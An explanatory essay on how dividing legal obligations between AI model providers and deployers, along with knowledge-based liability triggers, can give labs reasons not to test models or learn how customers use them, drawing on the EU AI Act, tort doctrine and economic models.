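# How splitting obligations between AI model providers and deployers shapes what labs choose to know

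## Who owes what when one company makes a model and another uses it?

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products, so the AI lab that trains and supplies the model is often not the company that uses it. Many laws therefore place some duties on the lab, which statutes usually call the provider or developer, and others on the deployer. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer that screens job applicants. Several of these laws, like much of the older law on accidents and defective goods, apply to a company only once it knows or intends something.

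A duty that begins when a company learns of a problem may backfire, because it gives the company a reason not to find out. Avoiding knowledge because it would bring a duty, a cost or blame is called strategic ignorance. Judging whether labs practise it takes evidence, and has to start with what role each company plays between the lab and the public, what each can see, and what courts count as knowing.

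### From the lab to the job applicant

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool uses an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's, to send the system a job description and a batch of CVs in a prompt the company designed. It gets back a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. The company has not changed the model, but it has changed the system's purpose, which is enough under the EU's AI Act to make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

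If the company then sells the tool to a retailer that is filling shop jobs, it becomes a downstream provider, a company that builds a product on a lab's model and supplies it to others. The retailer is the deployer, and its recruiters are the users. The applicants are what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) would call recipients, people on whom the AI acts although they had no part in making or running it. The whole sequence, from the lab to the applicants, is called the value chain.

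Real chains often have more links. The toolmaker may buy access from a cloud company instead of the lab. Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), points out that Microsoft and Amazon both host other companies' models, and that customers of these services have a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the lab. The toolmaker may also fine-tune the model (train it further on more specialised data) and then move the result to another host or to its own machines. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts with some autonomy, adds links while it runs, for example by calling a search engine whose operator doesn't know that a hiring tool is using it.

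Each company knows only part of the process, and a rejected applicant sees only an email. The lab knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and where the model tends to fail, but it does not know which shops are hiring or what happens to the shortlist. The toolmaker knows its prompt and its customers, but little about the training. The retailer knows the vacancies and whom it hired. It can also change the tool's behaviour without the toolmaker or the lab knowing. Schnurr gives the example of an HR department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. If the toolmaker switches to a newer version of the model, the rankings may shift and the retailer may not learn why.

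The case for dividing the duties is that the lab knows the model and the deployer knows the setting, so each takes on the duties its knowledge allows it to perform. Reed and colleagues argue that a law which puts every duty on one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a legal article on the same problem, allocates duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

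The weakness of the arrangement is that it depends on the two companies sharing what each knows. The AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing what information they will give the maker of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds no clear duty in the other direction, so a company that turns a general system into a hiring tool does not appear to have to tell the original provider.

### Not knowing and not wanting to know

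A lab may not know what its model can do, or it may not know what customers do with it. In the hiring case, one question about capability is whether the model ranks two CVs differently when they are identical except for the name. The lab can answer that alone, before release, with invented CVs. Whether anyone has built a hiring tool on the model is a question about use, and the lab can answer it only by looking at customers' traffic or by asking them. The costs and obstacles differ between the two kinds of question, and the motives may differ too, so a lab could test its models thoroughly without ever asking who buys access.

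Much of the ignorance in a value chain is unintentional. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why a company that uses AI may be unaware of risks from further up the chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when parts from different suppliers interact. Schnurr gives an example of such an interaction, in which no vendor ignored a known risk. A hospital links four AI systems from different vendors, and one vendor releases a routine update that makes its surgical risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. Another system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, and it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

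Some ignorance is hard to avoid. Schnurr writes that a provider with many API customers may find it difficult, if not impossible, to monitor every downstream use, and may have little visibility even with few customers. This claim calls for some caution. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Microsoft and other technology companies, and a lab that serves its own API receives the prompts. But a lab can receive prompts without understanding the customer's business, and it may receive nothing if its model runs on someone else's machines.

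Privacy law can even prevent a lab from learning how its customers use its model. Data protection law includes the principles of minimisation (collect no more personal data than the task needs) and purpose specification (say what the data is for, and keep to it). Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a significant tension between these principles and the drive to train ever larger models on ever more data. Monitoring raises the same difficulty. CVs are full of personal data, so a lab that stored every CV to find out which customers were recruiting could breach both principles.

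A company's ignorance is strategic if the company would have looked had the answer carried no consequences. Outsiders rarely see this motive directly, and a gap in the company's records proves little about it. Much better evidence is that the company had reason to suspect the answer and still skipped an easy, lawful check.

### What counts as knowing

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court imagined a used-car salesman who persuades a customer to buy a damaged car. Lawmakers can set different standards for what, if anything, the salesman must have known about the damage to be liable. The table extends the Court's example, starting with the standard that is easiest on the seller.

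| Standard | The salesman is liable if | Does not looking protect him? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | he wants the customer to end up with a faulty car | Yes |
| Actual knowledge | his mechanic has told him about the fault | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | he believes the car is probably faulty and sends the mechanic home before the inspection | Not if he arranged his own ignorance |
| Constructive knowledge | a reasonable salesman would have found the fault, whether or not he did | No |
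| Strict liability | the car is faulty and the fault hurts someone | No |

Under a constructive knowledge standard, a salesman who skips the inspection gains nothing, because the court asks what a reasonable person in his place would have known. Under strict liability, his state of mind does not matter. Patent law applies strict liability to direct infringers, so a company that sells someone else's patented invention without permission infringes the patent even if it has never heard of the patent.

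Proof of actual knowledge tends to come from a company's own files, and a recent AI case shows that these can include its safety research. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. One claim accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and even recklessness in not knowing is not enough. Google denied that it knew. In May 2025 the federal trial court in Florida let the claim proceed. Garcia had alleged that internal Google reports revealed defects in LaMDA, the Google model on which she said Character.AI had built its product, and that Google employees had researched the dangers of such models to users. The court had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true, and did not find that they were. The alleged research made it plausible that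 Google knew, and Garcia would have had less to plead against a company that had done none.

Courts use the doctrine of wilful blindness to deal with people who deliberately avoid knowing something. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that nobody may "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance. In 1899 the Supreme Court said much the same of a bank officer who certifies a cheque while purposely staying ignorant of whether the customer has the money. The Court first applied the doctrine to a civil patent dispute in *Global-Tech*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011).

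SEB, a French manufacturer, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, but did not tell him it had copied the design from SEB. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and others to infringe the patent. That claim requires the defendant to have known that the acts it induced were infringements.

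By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. It held that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if two conditions hold:

1. the defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists; and
2. the defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The appeals court had accepted a "known risk" of infringement together with "deliberate indifference" to it. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it required neither a belief that infringement was highly probable nor any active effort to avoid the truth. Wilful blindness therefore requires more than recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which is not knowing of a risk one should have known about. Pentalpha lost because it had chosen to copy an overseas model with no patent markings and had not told its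 own lawyer about the copying.

The test probably covers less of a lab's conduct than its name suggests. A lab would seem to meet both conditions if it cancels an evaluation because its staff expect a bad result, but neither if it never planned the evaluation and has only a general sense that some customers do risky things. But one of the appeals court decisions that the Supreme Court cited in support of its test treats ignorance as deliberate when a person has facts that point to a crime and intentionally fails to investigate them. On that reading, deciding not to look can itself be the deliberate action, which makes the test's boundary unclear. *Global-Tech* also interprets a federal patent statute, so a state court hearing an accident claim, or a European regulator, need not follow it.

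### When the maker of a part answers for the finished product

Long before AI, courts had to decide when a supplier should pay for harm from another company's product. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, asked whether a corn supplier could be liable when a distillery makes the corn into whisky, a bar serves it, and the drinker injures someone on the drive home. A more realistic case involved a manufacturer whose valve or chain ended up in another company's unsafe machine.

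The usual answer in the US is the component parts rule, which appears in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law on product liability. Courts that have adopted it include the Tennessee Supreme Court, in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Under the rule, a company that supplies a part is not liable for harm caused by the finished product, with two exceptions. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. The law firm Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* explains that the defect can be in the part's design, its manufacture or a missing warning. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. In California, the injured person has to prove one of these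 exceptions, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025). The commentary to that jury instruction justifies the rule on the grounds that suppliers of versatile goods such as chains, valves and sand cannot become experts in every product that might contain them.

A general-purpose model fits that reasoning fairly well because it is about as versatile as a component can be. The comparison is weaker when a lab serves its model through an API, because the lab then runs the component itself every time the hiring tool ranks a CV, while a valve maker's involvement ends when the valve leaves the factory. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the doctrine to AI and proposes that courts weigh, among other factors, the companies' relative expertise, whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use, and how far each company took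 part in the outcome.

The participation exception gives suppliers a reason to stay out of their customers' design work. The law firm Hodgson Russ advises suppliers that taking part in integration is "inherently risky", and cites a Minnesota court that refused to clear a motor supplier that had consulted repeatedly with a ventilator maker, helped design the ventilator and recommended which motor to use. The exception depends on a supplier's involvement, not its knowledge, so a lab could in principle study how customers use its model and keep its protection. But working closely with a customer is one of the main ways to learn what the customer is building, so a lab that stays out of the design is likely to know less about it.

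Garcia's lawsuit tested the component rule on an AI model too. The Florida court held that Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the product, and supplied the cloud infrastructure and chips without which it could not exist. The court found that this was enough to allege substantial participation. If other courts adopted that reading, it could extend liability to cloud companies as well as labs. The theory never went to trial. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported an agreement in principle in January 2026 to settle several such suits, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed Garcia's case,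 with 90 days for the parties to finalise the terms.

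## When does it pay a company not to find out?

Suppose the model behind the hiring tool may have a defect that makes it mark down CVs with ethnic-minority names. If the lab cares only about money, it will decide whether to test for the defect based on what the test costs, how likely the defect is, and how much of the resulting harm the lab would have to pay for.

### The testing condition

Let *p* be the chance that the model has the defect, *H* the harm if the lab releases the model without fixing it, *s* the share of that harm the lab must pay, *F* the cost of fixing the defect and *c* the cost of the test. Assume that the test is never wrong, that an unfixed defect always causes this harm, and that fixing the defect costs the lab less than its share of the harm (*F* < *sH*), so a lab that finds the defect fixes it.

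A lab that does not test expects to pay *psH*. A lab that tests pays *c* for certain and *F* with probability *p*. Testing is the cheaper choice when

*c* < *p*(*sH* − *F*)

The right-hand side is what the information is worth to the lab. *F* can be an engineering cost or the cost of whatever the law obliges a lab to do once it finds a defect, such as delaying the release.

The table works through an invented example in which *p* is 0.1, *H* is 100, *F* is 20 and the lab's test costs 3.

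| Who decides, and under what rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays for all the harm | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Lab pays for 40% of the harm | 4 | 5 | No |
| Deployer pays for 60%, and its own test costs 12 | 6 | 14 | No |
| Lab pays for all the harm, but only if it knew of the defect | 0 | 5 | No |
| Lab pays for all the harm, and the law treats an untested lab as knowing | 10 | 5 | Yes |
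| Lab pays for 40%, and the law treats an untested lab as knowing | 4 | 5 | No |

When the law assigns 40 percent of the harm to the lab and 60 percent to the deployer, neither of them tests. The lab would spend 5 to save 4, and the deployer would spend 14 to save 6. The deployer's test costs more because the deployer did not train the model and has to examine it from outside. Without a test, the lab, deployer and applicants together expect to lose 10, while a test by the lab would have reduced that total to 5.

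With these numbers, the lab tests only if it bears more than half of the harm. Making the deployer bear all of it would not help, because the deployer would still compare 10 with 14 and decline to test. Whether anyone tests depends on how much of the harm falls on the company that can test cheaply.

A knowledge trigger, which makes the lab pay only for defects it knew about, discourages testing more than splitting does. Splitting makes the information worth less to the lab, but at a 40% share the lab would still run any test that cost less than 2. Under the knowledge trigger, an untested lab expects to pay nothing. Even a free test would raise its expected costs by 2, because the test might find a defect that the lab would then have to fix.

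Split obligations and knowledge triggers are therefore separate causes of ignorance, and fixing one does not fix the other. If the law treats a lab that hasn't tested as if it knew of the risk, a lab that bears all the harm resumes testing, but a lab that bears 40% of it still does not.

### Why the deployer doesn't pay for the test

The split should not matter much if the two companies can make a deal. In the example, testing leaves the lab 1 worse off and saves the deployer 6, so both would be better off if the deployer paid the lab between 1 and 6 to test.

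With many customers, the deal is harder to reach. If sixty deployers each bore one sixtieth of the 60%, each would expect to lose 0.1, so none would pay the lab 1 on its own. Each would rather free ride and let the others pay. The lab could avoid this by testing first and charging every customer slightly more, but customers will pay extra for a tested model only if they can tell it from an untested one.

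This condition matters in theory too. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes an earlier model by Hay and Spier of products whose users harm other people. In this model, making users alone liable gives the ideal result if they can afford to pay for the harm and can see what the manufacturer has spent on safety, because they will pay more for a safer product. If they can't see that spending, the result may not hold.

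Test reports can also help a plaintiff, as Google's alleged internal research helped Garcia, and a deployer that commissions a test and reads the result then holds the same kind of document. If both companies are liable only for what they know, they jointly expect to pay nothing when nobody tests and 5 when the lab does. No payment between them can make testing attractive to both, so the contract that suits them doesn't call for a test. The rejected applicants bear the loss and take no part in the negotiation. Bargaining can fix a bad split of obligations, at least between a few well-informed companies, but it can't remove the incentive to avoid testing when liability depends on knowledge.

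### What liability and insurance do to the value of knowing

In the example, the lab that pays for all the harm tests exactly when testing is worthwhile for everyone. This matches a general result in the economics of accident law, for which the standard reference is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's findings. Under strict liability, a company that might cause harm gathers the socially ideal amount of information and takes the ideal amount of care. Under negligence, where a company pays only if it took too little care, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider the company's decision to inform itself or only the care it took.

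A negligence rule can even lead companies to investigate too much. According to the same summary, Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that a company which meets the legal standard of care avoids all liability, so information about how to meet it can be worth more to the company than to society. Fault-based liability therefore does not always reward ignorance, but it does when the court judges a company's conduct only against what the company happened to know.

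These results assume that companies have no insurance and are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and still find that a company may be better off without information, even when it is free. An uninformed company can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk. If it investigates, it will pay less if its activity proves safe and more if the activity proves dangerous. A cautious company may prefer the certainty of the average price to that gamble, under both strict liability and negligence.

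How far this applies to labs depends on what their insurers can see. In earlier work on negligence, the same authors found that information always had positive value to a company if its insurer could not tell whether the company had investigated. They also point out that insurers usually renew liability policies every year and can raise the premium after bad losses, so insured companies still have an incentive to be careful.

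### When a company must publish what it finds

A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, much as a knowledge trigger can, because a company that hasn't tested has nothing to disclose. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presented this as a paradox in which a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

In their model, testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested, so the seller can skip the test without buyers assuming a bad result.

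Real tests cost money, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes that cost in its model. Each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn how much harm the product does. The cost varies between firms, and buyers cannot see which firms have tested. A firm that has tested can prove its result to buyers. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers treat every silent firm as riskier than average.

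Buyers' suspicion of silent firms has a limit, because some of those firms really have not tested. Suppose that harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the average is 50, and that half of all firms test. Buyers who reason correctly will then assume that a silent firm's product does about 59 units of harm. A firm that finds 30 publishes the result. A firm that finds 80 stays silent and is treated as a 59, because buyers can't distinguish it from firms that never tested. In an older model by Grossman, every firm knows its own quality, so silence can't be mistaken for not having tested, and all firms end up disclosing.

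Mandatory disclosure makes testing less valuable to a firm. A firm that finds 80 can no longer hide it. And because the law forbids concealment, buyers no longer suspect a firm that never tested of hiding a bad result, so they treat its product as an average 50. More firms test under a voluntary rule, but buyers hear only the good results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for the public, but they found no simple condition for telling which.

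This conclusion depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that firms pay nothing for the harm they cause. They find the same pattern under negligence, because firms in their model always take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because buyers who will be fully compensated have no reason to care about the risk. This result fits a chatbot's paying customers better than it fits job applicants who never chose the hiring tool. Strict liability would still give the lab a reason to learn what it might owe the applicants.

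The law could make testing compulsory along with disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would work if regulators knew exactly which tests to demand, but doubt that they do. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. A regulator of AI models would have to specify tests for a product with far more uses than a bicycle.

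A company that does test may still choose a test that teaches it little. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) analyses a seller who does not know an asset's quality and can choose both the test and what to reveal. It concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. Counting how many labs test their models would therefore not show how much they learn from testing.

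Heavier penalties for concealment may not help either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modeled a seller who must pay damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value that he knew before the sale. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it. He is liable only for what he knew, much as under the knowledge trigger in the table.

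### A game between a lab and a downstream provider

So far each company has made its decision without reacting to what the law demands of the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game in which the reaction is the main point. One player is a lab that develops a general-purpose model. The other is a downstream provider that adapts it for a particular market. The game has four steps:

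1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The lab decides how safe to make the model.
4. The downstream provider sees that level and decides how much safety to add.

Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

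The paper's simplest worked case sets all the constants to 1. Suppose the companies also share revenue equally. If the lab brings the model to safety level *x* and the finished product reaches *S*, the lab earns ½*S* − *x*² and the downstream provider earns ½*S* − (*S* − *x*)². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, the product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

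The regulator now requires the downstream provider, but not the lab, to ensure a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The lab can then contribute nothing, because the law makes the downstream provider supply all 0.49. The lab's profit rises to 0.245, while the downstream provider earns about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in the market. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was with no rule.

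Under the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 causes a larger loss, about a quarter of the product's safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak minimum on the downstream provider reduces safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. The range of harmful minimums narrows as the downstream provider's share grows.

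Minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the lab must reach 0.5 and the downstream provider must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. Without the rule, the companies could not have relied on a promise to do this, because the downstream provider moves last and would have gained by doing less than it had agreed.

In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the weak rule to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. He adds that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

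The game is also more about effort than ignorance. Testing is one kind of safety effort, so a lab might well leave it to customers who are legally required to test. But the downstream provider in the game sees exactly how safe the model is when it arrives and can make up any shortfall. A toolmaker often can't do either, because some defects come from training data it has never seen. If the lab then does less safety work, nobody may make up the difference.

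De Chiara and colleagues model hidden effort. An expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, consults an AI system before choosing a course of action that could harm someone else. The system is reliable with some probability, and otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss, so a system that is reliable 80% of the time gives correct advice 90% of the time. The developer can spend money on reliability, though no one else sees how much, and the expert can pay to check the advice.

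An expert has the right incentives to check when she is liable. If the developer is liable instead, she has less reason to check because she can pass the cost of errors on to the developer, but only liability makes the developer invest in reliability that nobody can observe. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only where her checking is critical and liability induces her to do it. As the technology improves, checking matters less, and the case for making the developer liable becomes stronger.

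In the same model, the system can become less accurate when people get better at checking. As in Laufer's game, one company may do less because someone else can catch the mistakes. Together, the two models make a fairly good case against putting all the responsibility downstream, though both are theoretical and neither has been fitted to data on labs.

### Not wanting to know when no law is involved

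People sometimes avoid information even when it carries no legal consequence. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Each participant chose between six dollars for himself and one for a stranger, or five dollars each. When participants could see both people's payments, most chose the equal split.

In another version, the participant saw only his own payment. The stranger's payments were either the same as before or swapped, in which case the six-dollar option was also better for the stranger. The participant could find out which with one click, for free. Anyone who wanted to be fair had good reason to click, but many chose not to, and participants were significantly less generous than when they could see the stranger's payments from the start. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original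 paper, confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

In another version of the experiment, two people chose at the same time, and the stranger got the bad outcome only if both picked the selfish option. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), an account of the study on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that each was then much more likely to be selfish, since nobody could single out either for blame. A lab and a deployer that could each have prevented a harm are in a similar position.

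The participants were individuals playing for a few dollars, while a company has lawyers, committees and far more at stake, so we can infer little about labs from the size of the effect. But the result identifies a motive that the testing condition leaves out, which is to avoid feeling bound to act on the answer. A participant who did not care about the stranger would have lost nothing by clicking, so not knowing benefits people who would feel that obligation. A lab's staff may include many of them.

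### Reasons to look anyway

If a defect that harms applicants costs the lab *R* in lost business on top of any liability, the expected cost of not testing rises by *pR*. In the example, the lab that bears 40% of the harm would test once *R* exceeded 10. Under the knowledge trigger, *R* would have to exceed 50, because lost business alone would have to justify both the test and the repair. Concern for reputation can also discourage testing, because customers may more readily forgive a defect the lab missed than one its files show it found and left in place.

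Buyers grow more suspicious of silent firms as testing becomes more common. In the invented disclosure example, buyers treated a silent firm's product as doing 59 units of harm when half of all firms tested. If nine in ten tested, the figure would be about 76, because a silent firm would be more likely to be hiding a bad result. A lab that publishes no safety results when most others do would therefore face growing suspicion. This pressure works only on risks that buyers care about, and an employer may care less than its applicants do about who gets wrongly rejected.

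A lab's most dependable reason to test is that the results help it build a better product. If the results are worth *b* to its engineers and sales staff, the lab tests when *c* is less than *p*(*sH* − *F*) + *b*. In the example, a *b* of just over 1 is enough for the lab to test under the 40% split, and a *b* of just over 5 is enough under the knowledge trigger. A lab has to measure how well its model reads CVs in order to improve and sell it, so it will do so under almost any liability rule. It has much less commercial reason to find out which customers are screening job applicants and what happens to the people they turn down.

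## Do AI laws let a lab avoid duties by ruling out uses on paper?

The EU and the US state of Colorado both regulate AI tools that help employers choose between job applicants, but neither requires a lab to ask whether anyone has built such a tool on its AI. Both tie much of the lab's responsibility to the uses it intends, advertises or permits, so a lab can avoid duties by declaring that its product is not for hiring. How well the declaration works depends on details of drafting and, in the EU, on whether the toolmaker built on a finished chat system or a bare model.

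### The exception in Article 25

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust.

The toolmaker takes on these duties under Article 25(1)(c), because it has turned a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. It cannot easily meet them alone, so Article 25(2) makes the original provider cooperate. The EU amended the Act in 2026, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the new text is more specific about what cooperation means. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must, where relevant:

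- supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the new system complies;
- inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes"; and
- give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties don't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In the 2024 version of the Act, the exception mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation. The 2026 amendment, which made the help a lab must give more concrete, also added the duty to cooperate to the exception. This makes it clearer that a lab can avoid giving any help.

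Suppose the lab puts one such sentence in its terms and the toolmaker goes ahead anyway. The toolmaker is still the provider and has to satisfy the regulator, but the lab does not have to give it documentation, a list of failures or access for testing. The toolmaker also has a commercial reason to keep quiet about what it is building, because it is breaking the lab's terms. As Schnurr found, the Act does not appear to require the toolmaker to tell the lab, and the lab has no legal reason to ask.

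Even a lab that writes no disclaimer only has to pass on the failures it knows about. If it never ran the test with invented CVs, it has nothing to report about names. Polinsky and Shavell identified this weakness in rules that require disclosure but leave testing voluntary. The right to technical access partly makes up for it by letting the toolmaker run the CV test itself, though probably at greater cost.

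No lab has needed the exception for a hiring tool, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The rules for hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

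### A chat system or a bare model

Article 25(2) concerns AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the models inside them. Schnurr gives GPT as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which adds things like a user interface and safety filters to the model. A system and its model may come from different companies, as when Microsoft builds Copilot on an OpenAI model.

If the toolmaker builds on a finished chat system, it changes that system's purpose, so Article 25(2) applies, including its exception for labs that rule out high-risk uses. If the toolmaker instead takes a bare model and writes its own software around it, there is no earlier system whose purpose it could change, so it is the provider of a new high-risk system. The lab's duties then come from Articles 25(4) and 53, neither of which has such an exception.

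Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies a system, model, component or service that ends up in a high-risk system. The supplier and the high-risk system's provider must agree in writing on what information, access and other help the supplier will give. This help must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The 2024 text did not name models among the things supplied. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The amended Article 25(4) names models, but Article 25 itself sets no penalty.

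Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation for companies that intend to build on the model, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the data used to develop it and the acceptable-use policy (the lab's written list of what customers may not do with the model). Annex XII does not require the results of any bias tests. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from Article 53's documentation duty, and providers of the most capable models have further duties.

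Unlike the high-risk rules, Article 53 already applies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The table shows how the lab's position changes with the route.

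| The toolmaker builds on | The lab's terms | What the lab owes the toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| A finished chat system | Do not mention high-risk uses | Documentation, known failures and technical access under Article 25(2) |
| A finished chat system | Clearly rule out high-risk uses | Nothing under Article 25(2), but possibly a written agreement under Article 25(4) |
| A bare model | Either | A written agreement under Article 25(4) and general documentation under Article 53 |

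The two duties in the last row have very different effects on what the lab learns. It can meet Article 53 with one document for all its customers, without knowing who any of them are. But a toolmaker that asks for an Article 25(4) agreement has to reveal that it is building a high-risk system. If companies follow that rule, labs will routinely hear about hiring tools.

Labs will have some influence over which route applies. A lab that sells API access may deliver the model with filters and instructions already attached, and the more it adds, the more easily it can call the product a system and rely on the exception.

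The table has "possibly" because Article 25(4) lists AI systems as well as models among the things a company might supply, so a lab that has ruled out high-risk uses of its chat system may still owe the toolmaker a written agreement. Schnurr considers the point unresolved and suggests letting suppliers opt out of Article 25(4) as well. To prevent "superficial declarations", Schnurr would deny the opt-out to a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and either marketed its product for such uses or knew of the use and accepted it.

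Nothing in Article 25(4) currently depends on what the lab knows. Schnurr's proposal would close one loophole but open another, because a lab with a disclaimer would be safer if it stayed unaware of how its model was used. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the toolmaker about the high-risk system, and let information pass from one contract to the next. This is more practical than making the toolmaker track down every supplier. But a lab that sells through a cloud company would deal only with that company, and might never learn that a hiring tool exists.

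### The good-faith test that the EU dropped

An earlier draft of the Act set stricter conditions on disclaimers. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a version that would have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose. Article 4c of that draft exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reasons to consider that the system might be misused. A provider that detected misuse, or heard of it from someone else, had to take proportionate measures to prevent more.

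The final Act has no good-faith condition. A lab whose sales staff know that recruiters are among its best customers probably could not have relied on draft Article 4c, but Article 25(2) of the final Act on its face requires only a clear statement.

It is less clear that Article 4c would have led labs to learn more. A court might have read "sufficient reasons" as what a reasonable provider would suspect. Few exclusions would have survived that reading, because it is widely known that language models can rank CVs. But a court might have considered only the reasons that the particular lab had, and a lab that never looked at its customers would have had fewer. The duty to act on misuse would have begun only when the lab detected it or was told, so a lab that detected no misuse would often have had no duty to act.

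The exception in Article 25(2) depends only on what the lab has specified, so a lab that investigates and discovers a hiring tool does not lose the exception. The final text therefore doesn't discourage labs from investigating, which the draft could have done, but it gives them no reason to investigate either.

### What the Commission's draft guidelines would change

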